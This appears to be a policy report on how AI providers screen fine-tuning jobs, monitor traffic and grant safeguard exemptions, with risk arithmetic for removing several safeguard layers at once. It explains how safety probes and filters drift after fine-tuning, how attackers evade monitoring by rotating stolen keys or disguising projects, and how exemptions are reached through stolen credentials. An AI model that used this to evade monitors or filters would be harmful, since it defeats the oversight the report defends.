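### How well screening and testing catch misuse

Screening the training file works best when customers upload openly harmful examples, and works badly when each example looks innocent and the harm comes from the set as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight malicious fine-tuned models of this second kind and five harmless ones, all trained from GPT models through OpenAI's interface. Basic content moderation of the training data caught none of the eight malicious models.

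They then gave the job to an auditing agent, a language model that could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests. The agent scored each model's risk from 0 to 10, and the researchers set a threshold that allowed a false alarm rate of about 1%.

| What the auditing agent could use | Malicious audits detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| A standard safety test only | 19.4% |
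| The training data only | 23.1% |
| Both models, the data and a standard test | 35.6% |
| All tools, including tests adapted to what it found in the data | 56.2% |

The standard test did poorly because some malicious models behaved well under ordinary questioning and misbehaved only in conditions their trainer knew about. This is a serious limitation for a provider that tests a finished model only with a fixed list of questions. Reading the training data helped the agent work out what else to test, so a provider should give the people or software testing the finished model access to that data.

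The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Each set of tools was tested in 100 audits of harmless models, 20 for each of the five, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones when few jobs are malicious. If a provider received 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 were malicious, then at the rates above the agent would catch about 56 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless jobs, so roughly one alarm in twenty would be real. The provider could reasonably use such alarms to choose jobs for human review, but not to reject customers automatically.

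The agent also struggled with benign training that had slightly weakened a model's safety by accident. Some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct, since ordinary training can create real vulnerabilities. This gap is a problem for anyone designing access tiers, because the honest customer with a slightly weakened model is probably the most common case.

### Filters and monitoring around a fine-tuned model

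Real-time classifiers can still run on a fine-tuned model's traffic, and offline monitoring still works if the provider stores that traffic. Whether they work as well as they did before fine-tuning depends largely on what data they analyze.

Many classifiers read only the text of prompts and answers. These are fairly easy to reuse on a fine-tuned model, because a dangerous instruction is dangerous whichever model wrote it. They could still lose some accuracy if the customer has trained its model to use a specialist shorthand or an unusual format that was rare in the classifier's training data. A provider can check this by running the classifier on sample answers from the fine-tuned model.

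Activation probes are more closely tied to one model. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a second stage, where a probe and a separate language model evaluate them together. The system used one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier design and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. But if fine-tuning caused the first probe to miss a harmful exchange, that exchange would never reach the stronger second stage.

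Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze them, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes for whether a request called for a refusal degraded least.

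*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is more reassuring. It reports that probes kept similar accuracy on instruction-tuned and distilled successors in four model families (a distilled model is trained on another model's output). Part of the disagreement probably comes from how Duan counted. He included probes at six depths in each model, and many of the large drops occurred at particular depths, whereas a provider would normally pick a depth that worked well. Almost half of his large drops also came from the private-information probes. A well-placed probe for harmful requests may therefore hold up better than his headline figures suggest.

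Fine-tuning can cause a filter to make more errors even if its probe's AUC stays the same, because AUC measures only how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. For example, a filter might block any prompt that the probe scores above 90 out of 100. If fine-tuning raises every score by five points, the ranking doesn't change, but the filter starts blocking harmless prompts that used to score between 85 and 90. If every score falls by five points, harmful prompts that used to score between 90 and 95 get through.

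In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how updating a model affects guardrail probes that are left unchanged. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Most providers would notice a fifteenfold rise in false alarms quickly because customers would complain, but customers wouldn't complain about a filter that had become too lenient.

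These were public updates by model developers rather than customers' own training runs, but a fine-tuned model poses the same risk to a frozen threshold. The repairs take little work. In Duan's tests, adjusting for the shift in the model's internal numbers repaired all 111 degraded cases that needed it, without newly labelled examples. Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to its target by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. The provider also needs to run known harmful prompts, since a correct false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the filter still catches misuse.

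Zero data retention makes the repair less reliable. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent experiment in which resetting the threshold worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those originally used to set it. A provider that keeps none of a customer's prompts must either use its own, which may be very different from the customer's, or ask the customer for a sample. The provider stores the fine-tuned model even when it deletes the traffic, so it can repeat its safety tests at any time.

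### What the providers currently offer and check

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost the ability to train new ones in July. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of them.

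OpenAI has only partly documented the protections around its fine-tuned models. In a June 2026 copy of *Safety checks*, OpenAI said it ran safety checks on all fine-tuned models. The current version has a more detailed process, in which software sorts requests by risk and OpenAI cuts off organisations that keep sending dangerous ones. That process concerns GPT-5, so an auditor can't assume that it also covers a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

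Microsoft was still expanding its fine-tuning service in April 2026, when it announced that customers could train OpenAI's o4-mini from more than 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026). *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as it stood in November 2025, describes the company's checks. Microsoft screens the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model, blocks the model if harmful answers in those categories exceed a set rate, and keeps only the verdict.

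Customers can't change the thresholds for these checks, and custom filter settings don't affect the thresholds. A managed customer with its guardrails switched off therefore faces the same checks as everyone else. This is a good way to stop one exemption from weakening another safeguard, but none of the four categories is aimed at computer attacks.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers train its Nova models through continued general training, training on example answers, and training on preferences between answers, according to its *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025) reports that Nova Forge, a service that allows deeper training, costs $100,000 a year. Like Google's invoiced billing, this price is little evidence of what a customer intends to train.

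Amazon's checks are less clear. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that classifiers "may" run on fine-tuned models, and that a fine-tuning job could fail if automated tests found answers that broke another developer's terms. That wording doesn't obviously cover Amazon's own Nova models. By October, AWS had rewritten the page, which no longer mentioned fine-tuned models. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to set up alerts for jailbreak prompts in their training data. This protects an honest company from a rogue employee, but it doesn't protect AWS if the company itself is dishonest.

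Amazon's retention terms come closest to showing whether a customer can combine fine-tuning with zero retention. Under AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can set zero retention for a whole account in a region or for one project, which blocks any model that requires retention. The setting applies to all models the customer calls from there. That would seem to include customised models, but AWS doesn't mention them.

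| Provider | Who can fine-tune | Training data screened | Finished model tested | No retention on the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recent users only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, in 13 categories | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Service open in April 2026; conditions unknown | Yes, in four categories | Yes, in the same four | Unknown |
| Amazon | Customers of the Nova training services | Unknown | Partly, under the April 2026 terms | Probably, by account or project |
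| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Google's row has no answers because its filter and logging terms for ordinary Gemini models aren't evidence about models that customers have fine-tuned. An auditor should ask Google the four questions directly.

### When a fine-tuning customer also asks for reduced filtering

The provider should first find out why the customer wants fewer filters. If the customer began complaining after fine-tuning, the filter's threshold may have shifted, and the provider can reset it without granting an exemption. Many customers might then not need to apply for one, and the filter would stay in place for a model whose refusals may already be weaker.

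If the customer needs answers that the filter blocks, the provider can often keep the two exemptions on different models. A drug company could use a fine-tuned model with full filtering to write reports in its house format, and the standard model with reduced filtering for questions about toxicity. The company has both exemptions, but no request goes to a model that lacks both protections. The provider has to enforce the separation in its own systems, for example by tying the filter setting to a model's ID instead of the customer's account.

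When work needs both on one model, the provider can do the retraining itself, as Amazon does for customers with approved business uses. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* lists two main controls, the model's own training and a separate model that moderates its answers. Hu explains in *Teaching models to forget* that AWS produces the relaxed settings with a form of unlearning, which trains the model to refuse fewer requests. AWS can test such a model once and offer it to many customers. It keeps fixed controls on child safety and privacy.

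AWS offers only three broad settings: one for malware and other security topics, one that combines dangerous activities, sensitive content and fairness, and one for everything. A publisher that only wants profanity in its fiction would have to take the setting that also covers weapons and controlled substances. An auditor should ask AWS whether its approval relaxes the separate moderating model as well as the retrained one.

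If the provider removes filters from a model the customer has trained, it should limit the exemption to the topics the customer needs and test the model's refusals on those topics beforehand. The approval should cover one version of the model and lapse when the customer trains another. Vetting the customer can't replace testing the model. When Anthropic vetted users for exemptions from its classifiers in 2025, it examined their legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security, but an organisation could do well on all three and still train a model that has stopped refusing.

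## Estimating the risk when safeguards are removed together

Once a provider knows which safeguards a customer can lose, it can roughly estimate how much the loss matters with a few multiplications, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not confidently quantify the risk of catastrophic misuse because there were no solid real-world statistics. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing sets of exemptions, since some of the differences are large enough to remain even if the inputs are badly wrong.

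### Multiplying the miss rates

Attempts are easier to count than single requests. An attempt is one person's whole project, such as the weeks of questions someone might need answered to produce a weapon. A layer's miss rate is the share of attempts it fails to stop. Monitoring misses an attempt if the provider doesn't notice it in time to cut the person off before they have what they need.

Let r, c and o be the miss rates of refusal training, real-time classifiers and offline monitoring. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

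m = r × c × o.

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose refusal training misses 20% of attempts, classifiers miss 5% and monitoring misses 30%. Then m = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003, so three attempts in 1,000 get past every layer. With the classifiers alone, 50 in 1,000 would.

An exemption that removes a layer raises that layer's miss rate to 1. Removing monitoring therefore makes an attempt about three times as likely to succeed (1/0.3), removing refusal training makes it five times as likely, and removing the classifiers makes it 20 times as likely. These factors multiply, so an attempt on an account with none of the three layers is 333 times as likely to succeed.

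### Adding the exempt accounts

Let q be the share of harmful attempts that people make through exempt accounts, and let e be the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The share of all attempts that succeeds is then

T = (1 − q)m + qe,

and exempt accounts are responsible for a share qe/T of the successes.

Suppose q is 1%. Of 1,000 attempts, 990 go through ordinary accounts, and about three of those succeed. The other ten go through exempt accounts, and if those accounts have none of the three layers, all ten succeed. The total rises from about three to about 13, and about 77% of the successes come through exempt accounts.

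| Layers missing on exempt accounts | Chance that an exempt attempt succeeds (e) | Share of all attempts that succeeds (T) | Successes through exempt accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.0030 | 1% |
| Monitoring | 0.01 | 0.0031 | 3% |
| Refusals | 0.015 | 0.0031 | 5% |
| Refusals and monitoring | 0.05 | 0.0035 | 14% |
| Classifiers | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| Classifiers and monitoring | 0.2 | 0.0050 | 40% |
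| Refusals and classifiers | 0.3 | 0.0060 | 50% |
| All three | 1 | 0.0130 | 77% |

Exemptions do far more damage when the same accounts hold all of them than when they are spread across different accounts, even if each exemption seems acceptable by itself. If three separate groups of accounts each lacked a different layer and each received 1% of harmful attempts, about 3.8 attempts in 1,000 would succeed, less than one more than if nobody had an exemption. If a single group lacked all three layers and received 1% of the attempts, ten more attempts in 1,000 would succeed than if nobody had an exemption.

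### Common-cause failure

Engineers who design safety systems for industrial plants have worked on the same problem for decades. Two pressure sensors should protect a plant better than one, but both can fail together if solids block the pipe fitting they share or if someone has miscalibrated them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the protections have in common that exposes them all to that fault. With exemptions, the root cause might be a mistaken approval or a stolen key, and the coupling factor is the customer status that removes several layers. A provider can therefore make mistakes and thefts rarer or stop one status from affecting so many layers.

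The most widely used way to estimate common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides the failure rate λ of each component into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Take two identical components, either of which is enough to keep the plant safe. Suppose staff test them at intervals of τ and find hidden failures only during those tests. The average probability that both are out of action when the plant needs them is approximately

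[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

If λτ is 0.02, one component would be out of action 1% of the time on average. With no shared causes, the probability that the pair fails is about 0.00013. With β at 10%, it rises to 0.0011, about eight times as high, and shared causes account for 90% of it. Their share is so large because a single shared cause disables both components, without the need for two independent failures to coincide. Exempt accounts have the same effect in the safeguard example, where ordinary attempts must get past three layers and exempt attempts may face none.

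β is a share of failures and q is a share of attempts, so the two calculations are not interchangeable. The beta-factor model also assumes that every common-cause failure disables all the components, which would exaggerate the effect of a status that removes two layers out of three. Fleming's version was for identical components. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that engineers can adapt it to different components by using a type of average failure rate, but that the results may be unrealistic if the rates differ greatly.

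A provider can usually avoid these problems. Engineers use a general factor like β when they don't have data on particular shared causes, and otherwise add each cause to the model explicitly. A provider should know which layers each status removes, so it can give each combination its own term:

T = (1 − q₁ − q₂ − …)m + q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + …

Finding all the shared causes is harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic overlooked. On the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, a software flag intended for internal use switched off both the blocking of biological weapons content and the logging of flagged traffic. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report.

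Anthropic later had a model scan everything the contractors had written. The scan marked 62 conversations as high-risk, not counting traffic from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate safety testing. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They could check only because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, which it would not have for a customer with zero data retention.

### Monitoring and the length of a project

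The miss rate of 0.3 for monitoring is an average over projects of different lengths, and the length makes a big difference. Let d be the chance that monitoring detects misuse in any one session. If every session is a fresh chance, a project of n sessions passes unnoticed with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting a project in each session, a one-session project goes unnoticed 95% of the time, a ten-session project 60% of the time, and a 40-session project 13% of the time. The miss rate of 0.3 corresponds to a project of about 23 sessions. Without monitoring, a project of any length always goes unnoticed.

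Monitoring therefore does little against someone who needs a single answer, but it cuts the chance that a 40-session project goes unnoticed by a factor of almost eight. If all the attempts in the earlier example took 40 sessions, accounts exempt from both classifiers and monitoring would produce 61% of the successes instead of 40%.

Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards around long projects, but it acknowledged that someone might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and then carry it out without further help. Some attacks with stolen access are also very short. Business Standard (2026) reports a case from May 2026, described by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests to a company's AI service in two minutes. Analyzing stored text afterward couldn't have stopped this attack, but limiting the number of requests might have, without the provider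 needing to read any of them.

Even in a long project, monitoring may detect misuse late. If it has a 5% chance of detecting misuse in each session, detection takes 20 sessions on average, and by then the person responsible may already have much of what they wanted.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who goes unnoticed in one session will often go unnoticed in the next. Suppose half of attackers disguise their work so well that monitoring never flags it, and monitoring has a 10% chance of flagging each session from the other half. The average detection rate is still 5% per session, but 51% of 40-session projects go unnoticed instead of 13%.

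Comparing stored sessions can make detection better than the formula suggests, because the evidence builds up as a project goes on.

### How attackers reach exempt accounts

A harmful attempt can come through an exempt account if the provider approves a malicious applicant, a thief steals an approved customer's key, or someone with legitimate access misuses it.

There is little public evidence about malicious applicants who passed a provider's checks. The closest case involves contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms, who had been vetted by outside vendors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors before April 2026. Many of the vendors screened people too loosely to stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. The same weakness could arise wherever a provider approves an organisation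 and lets it choose the users.

Stolen keys are much better documented. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from enterprise customers, and that these cases were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that this is because requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time.

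Besides the extortionists who used one stolen key for three weeks, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in the spring of 2026. The attacker went after European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted. A program the attacker had written searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked, and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. Monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour on one key would have trouble detecting this, because each key carries only part of the campaign.

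Thieves can also pass their access on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services. The group altered what the services could do and resold the access along with instructions for producing prohibited material, such as fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft doesn't explain exactly how the group altered the services. But if an account lets its owner switch off a filter, a thief who gains full control of the account can probably do the same.

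Requiring a strong login doesn't close this route, because some malware steals session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in. A thief who reuses one skips both the password and any second check. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data stolen by such malware from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of tokens that still worked.

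In most of these cases, the companies don't say whether the stolen credentials carried any exemption. The contractors' case is clearer. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models without permission. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological weapons content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

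That may be the incident that *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described that month. A small group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to the model on the day it was announced, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that thousands of people in those companies had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The number of people matters at least as much as the number of customers. Suppose each person has a one in 100,000 chance per year of misusing their access or letting someone else get it. An organisation with 100 exempt users would then have a 0.1% chance of at least one such event in a year, while one with 10,000 would have an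 almost 10% chance.

A customer that builds a public product on an exempt account can extend the exemption to many more people. Every user of the product may benefit from it, although the provider has vetted only the company. Restricting the exemption to internal work removes most of this risk.

### Why q can exceed the exempt share of customers

Attackers look for the easiest route, so they may use exempt accounts much more often than the number of such accounts would suggest. Let x be the share of accounts with exemptions, and suppose an exempt account is k times as likely as an ordinary one to carry a harmful attempt. Then

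q = kx / (kx + 1 − x).

If one account in 1,000 is exempt and k is 10, q is about 1%, as in the earlier example.

The value of k depends partly on what the exemption offers. Suppose an attacker cares only about success and can either use an ordinary account or try to get an exempt one. In the example, an ordinary attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time, while an attempt without any safeguards always succeeds. The attacker should therefore try to get an account without safeguards if the chance of getting one is above 0.3%. The threshold is 5% for an account that lacks only classifiers and 1.5% for one that lacks classifiers and monitoring. Each threshold is the product of the miss rates of the layers removed.

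Real attackers also consider cost and the risk of arrest, but they will still have more reason to pursue an account that lacks several safeguards. The table of exemptions keeps q at 1% in every row, so it probably understates how much worse joint exemptions are.

Anthropic reports that some criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar methods. The attacker's stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen approaches to reaching it all failed.

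### Anthropic's estimate of this threat

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed seven ways in which someone might get a model's sustained help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Threat variant 4" was the misuse of a trusted user's exemption, either by an approved user or by someone who had stolen an approved customer's key. Anthropic considered this unlikely overall because of its vetting, its security requirements for trusted users, its monitoring of their usage, and its checks for leaked keys. It was also paying outside firms to look for markets in stolen keys, particularly keys from exempt organisations.

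By February 2026, Anthropic had changed its assessment to "unlikely, though not implausible". It planned more exemptions and wrote that it would need to keep improving its process to stop them from adding too much risk. It had already begun to exempt individual employees at large organisations instead of the whole organisation, which reduces the number of people who could misuse or lose the access.

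The 2025 judgement was reasonable for a small group of vetted and monitored users. It is harder to apply to a customer with zero data retention, since monitoring was one of the four reasons for it. It also doesn't show that exempt accounts contribute little to the risk compared with ordinary ones. If exempt accounts have none of the three layers, half of all successes in the example come through them once q reaches 0.3%. Misuse of exemptions could therefore be unlikely and still be the main remaining danger.

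The credential thefts of 2026 make stolen keys look like a more plausible route, but they don't show how likely that route is for weapons, because the cases that Anthropic describes in detail mostly involve extortion, espionage and data theft. In its 2026 misuse review, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. This is some evidence that the controls on its most capable models were working, although the review could only include misuse that Anthropic had found.

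### How far the example depends on its assumptions

Safeguard layers are not fully independent for ordinary users either, because a single jailbreak can get past both refusal training and classifiers. Anthropic planned for this in 2025. To detect such jailbreaks, it relied on offline monitoring, safety testing, outside intelligence and payments to people who reported them.

Suppose 1% of all attempts use a technique that defeats all three layers at once. About 13 in 1,000 ordinary attempts then succeed, up from three. If another 1% of attempts go through accounts without safeguards, the total rises to about 23 successes per 1,000 attempts, and the exempt accounts' share of successes falls from 77% to 44%. This is only because ordinary accounts have become less safe, and the exemptions still add about ten of those successes. For an exemption from classifiers alone, the share falls from 17%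 to 5%.

An auditor who has test data should measure each layer on the attempts that got past the earlier layers. If classifiers miss 5% of harmful attempts in general but 20% of those that got past refusal training, the formula should use 20%.

Good vetting can make q much smaller. If one account in 1,000 is exempt and exempt accounts are a tenth as likely as ordinary ones to carry a harmful attempt, q is only 0.01%. Even if those accounts lack all three layers, they produce about 3% of successful harmful attempts. That is fewer than a poorly vetted group would add if it lacked only classifiers and had a q of 1%. So the number of layers removed is not enough to rank exemptions by risk. But vetting reduces q this far only if the customer keeps its keys secure.

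Anthropic's feedback platforms ran without filters for 11 months. About 50,000 people had access, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse, which suggests that q may be low even where vetting is weak. However, many contractors may not have known that the filters were off. A customer that has applied for an exemption knows it has one, and a thief who reads the customer's files may also know.

The example also counts all successes equally, which probably makes exempt accounts look safer than they are. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge on chemical weapons, successful jailbreaks often produced less detailed answers than a model without safeguards. The jailbroken answers scored lower on seven of the eight questions, averaging 4.8 points per question against 7.0. Anthropic noted that participants stopped once an answer was good enough to pass, so the true gap may be smaller. A person with an exempt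 account would get the full answer without needing a jailbreak.

However, someone who gets past the safeguards may still fail to cause harm. In a trial described by Anthropic, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, and those who had only the internet scored 25%, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may help more.

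A provider can't reliably replace the guess for q with a figure from its own records if exempt accounts have no monitoring. Dividing the harmful attempts it has found on exempt accounts by all those it has found would give too low an answer. Suppose people make 990 harmful attempts through ordinary accounts and ten through exempt ones, and monitoring finds 70% of the ordinary attempts but none of the others. The records would contain 693 cases, all on ordinary accounts, so the estimate of q would be zero instead of 1%. The provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own monitoring, such as reports from customers, searches for leaked keys and outside tips like the one that exposed the contractors.

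## Approving each exemption separately

A provider can reduce the risk from joint exemptions by deciding on each one separately and tying it to one piece of work. A dishonest applicant then needs several approvals, and someone who steals a key gets only that key's exemptions. OpenAI and Anthropic now do much of this for security work and biology.

### Steps for granting one exemption

1. **Stated purpose.** The customer describes the work and shows what the safeguard prevents, ideally with examples of blocked requests.
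2. **Identity and organisation.** The provider checks who is applying, whether the organisation exists, and whether the applicant has authority to act for it.
3. **Named project.** The exemption covers one project or a list of named people, and the rest of the customer's account keeps its safeguards.
4. **Limited subject matter.** The provider relaxes the safeguard only for the topics that the work needs.
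5. **Off by default.** Approval makes the exemption available, but someone still has to switch it on.
6. **Expiry.** The approval ends on a set date, or earlier if the work, the staff or the model changes.
7. **Revocation.** The provider can withdraw this one exemption quickly without closing the account.

Checking the purpose and the applicant makes a mistaken approval less likely. The remaining steps limit the damage from a mistake or a stolen key.

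*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a similar review for models with dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both helpful and harmful purposes. An AI company could ask customers for a statement of intended use, much as many universities require researchers to submit dual-use protocols for approval. It could also vet customers the way banks do to prevent money laundering. The paper treats limits on fine-tuning access as a separate restriction, because customers could otherwise train dual-use capabilities into a model without oversight. This is a reason to be cautious about granting fine-tuning access, in addition to the risk of weakening refusals.

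### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, includes a programme that gives vetted customers "reduced refusals" on security work. The programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments that the system's owner has authorised, and for controlled research into vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

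OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks for identification and details of the applicant's professional use, and applicants must agree to answer further questions even after they get access. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona next checks the business, and OpenAI then decides whether the customer is eligible and suitable. OpenAI confirms which users, models and workspace the approval covers, and the customer's administrator switches on access for them.

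What an approval changes depends on the model:

| Model | No Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
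| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals after a further approval |

The word "usually" covers an exception that an administrator could easily miss. According to OpenAI, a user with only Blue access can get reduced refusals on the three models in that row if the user's organisation has Red approval. In its onboarding guide, the company says Blue keeps standard safeguards on Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but doesn't mention the exception. A bank that obtained Red for ten testers might therefore also loosen the safeguards for a hundred analysts with Blue.

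To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs Red approval and then a separate approval for the model. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests to the model only from approved network addresses. This helps protect against stolen keys, because a thief would also have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

After approval, an owner of the customer's API organisation still has to turn Daybreak on for a particular project, which can't be the default one. Each request can then select Daybreak or standard safeguards. On GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that leaves out the setting gets standard safeguards. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a switch that is off by default. Some older models keep their previous behaviour in products without the switch, so an auditor can't assume that every model needs activation for each request. The setting keeps honest users from loosening safeguards by accident,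 but someone who steals the project's key can select Daybreak.

The phrase "reduced refusals" is slightly misleading. OpenAI distinguishes system-level controls, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals by the model itself. It says Daybreak can reduce some system-level blocks, but the model may still refuse. So on ordinary models, Daybreak seems to relax real-time classifiers more than refusal training. The Cyber models are different models, and their refusal training may also differ, so an auditor should ask about them separately.

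Customers may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work. They can't resell it, build it into a product or give outside users access to it, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme for customer-facing work. A company that also runs a public chatbot can keep Daybreak in an internal project and leave the chatbot's project unchanged.

OpenAI approves trusted access and zero data retention separately. A customer that wants both must request zero data retention for the exact API organisation and endpoint, and for GPT-6 Cyber it generally also needs a monitoring system designed for unretained traffic. A customer that gets both approvals can still hold both exemptions on one project.

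A contract or purchase isn't enough to get access to Daybreak either, unlike with Google's old billing route. But commercial status affects who can apply. Another version of OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells organisations to ask their account representative about Red. So customers with close commercial ties to OpenAI may still have both Red access and no-retention terms more often than chance would predict.

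### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, so many honest professionals need an exemption. Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access. Anthropic then replaced it with three, so that security teams could apply for the level that best suited their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

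| Level | Main work | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

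At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It doesn't say which of these prohibitions its classifiers enforce and which are only rules for customers. The approval changes only the security safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about pathogens is subject to the same biology filters as everyone else.

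Approval covers one organisation in Anthropic's systems, which may be only part of a company. A company's Claude account and its API account count as two organisations, and each needs its own application. At the upper two levels, administrators can add only people from the team named in the application. If the API organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access and the safeguards apply again until it is back within the limit.

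A security firm needs another approval to use Claude for its clients, and a separate one for each service or product. Anthropic currently accepts services in which the firm's staff run the model and review everything the client receives. It also accepts some defensive products that don't let customers direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products whose customers can write prompts. These limits remove much of the risk from public products built on exempt accounts.

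The classifier exemptions that Anthropic introduced in 2025 were narrower in some ways. They were limited to organisations Anthropic already had a relationship with, and covered only certain classifier actions. Anthropic could turn the classifiers back on in response to possible misuse or use outside the agreed scope. Restoring a classifier harms an innocent customer much less than closing its account, so a provider can reasonably restore one on weaker evidence. Under the current programme, Anthropic can likewise narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

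Under the programme's earlier version, a customer could also have two exemptions without any one request having both. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, let its customers use Anthropic's programme through its own service. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, an administrator turns on the exemption for one group of users. Requests to the models with relaxed safeguards are then excluded from zero data retention, while everything else on the account keeps its normal privacy settings.

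### Expiry is the weakest step

Neither company's public guidance gives an end date for a security approval. A customer could finish the work that justified the exemption and keep the exemption for years.

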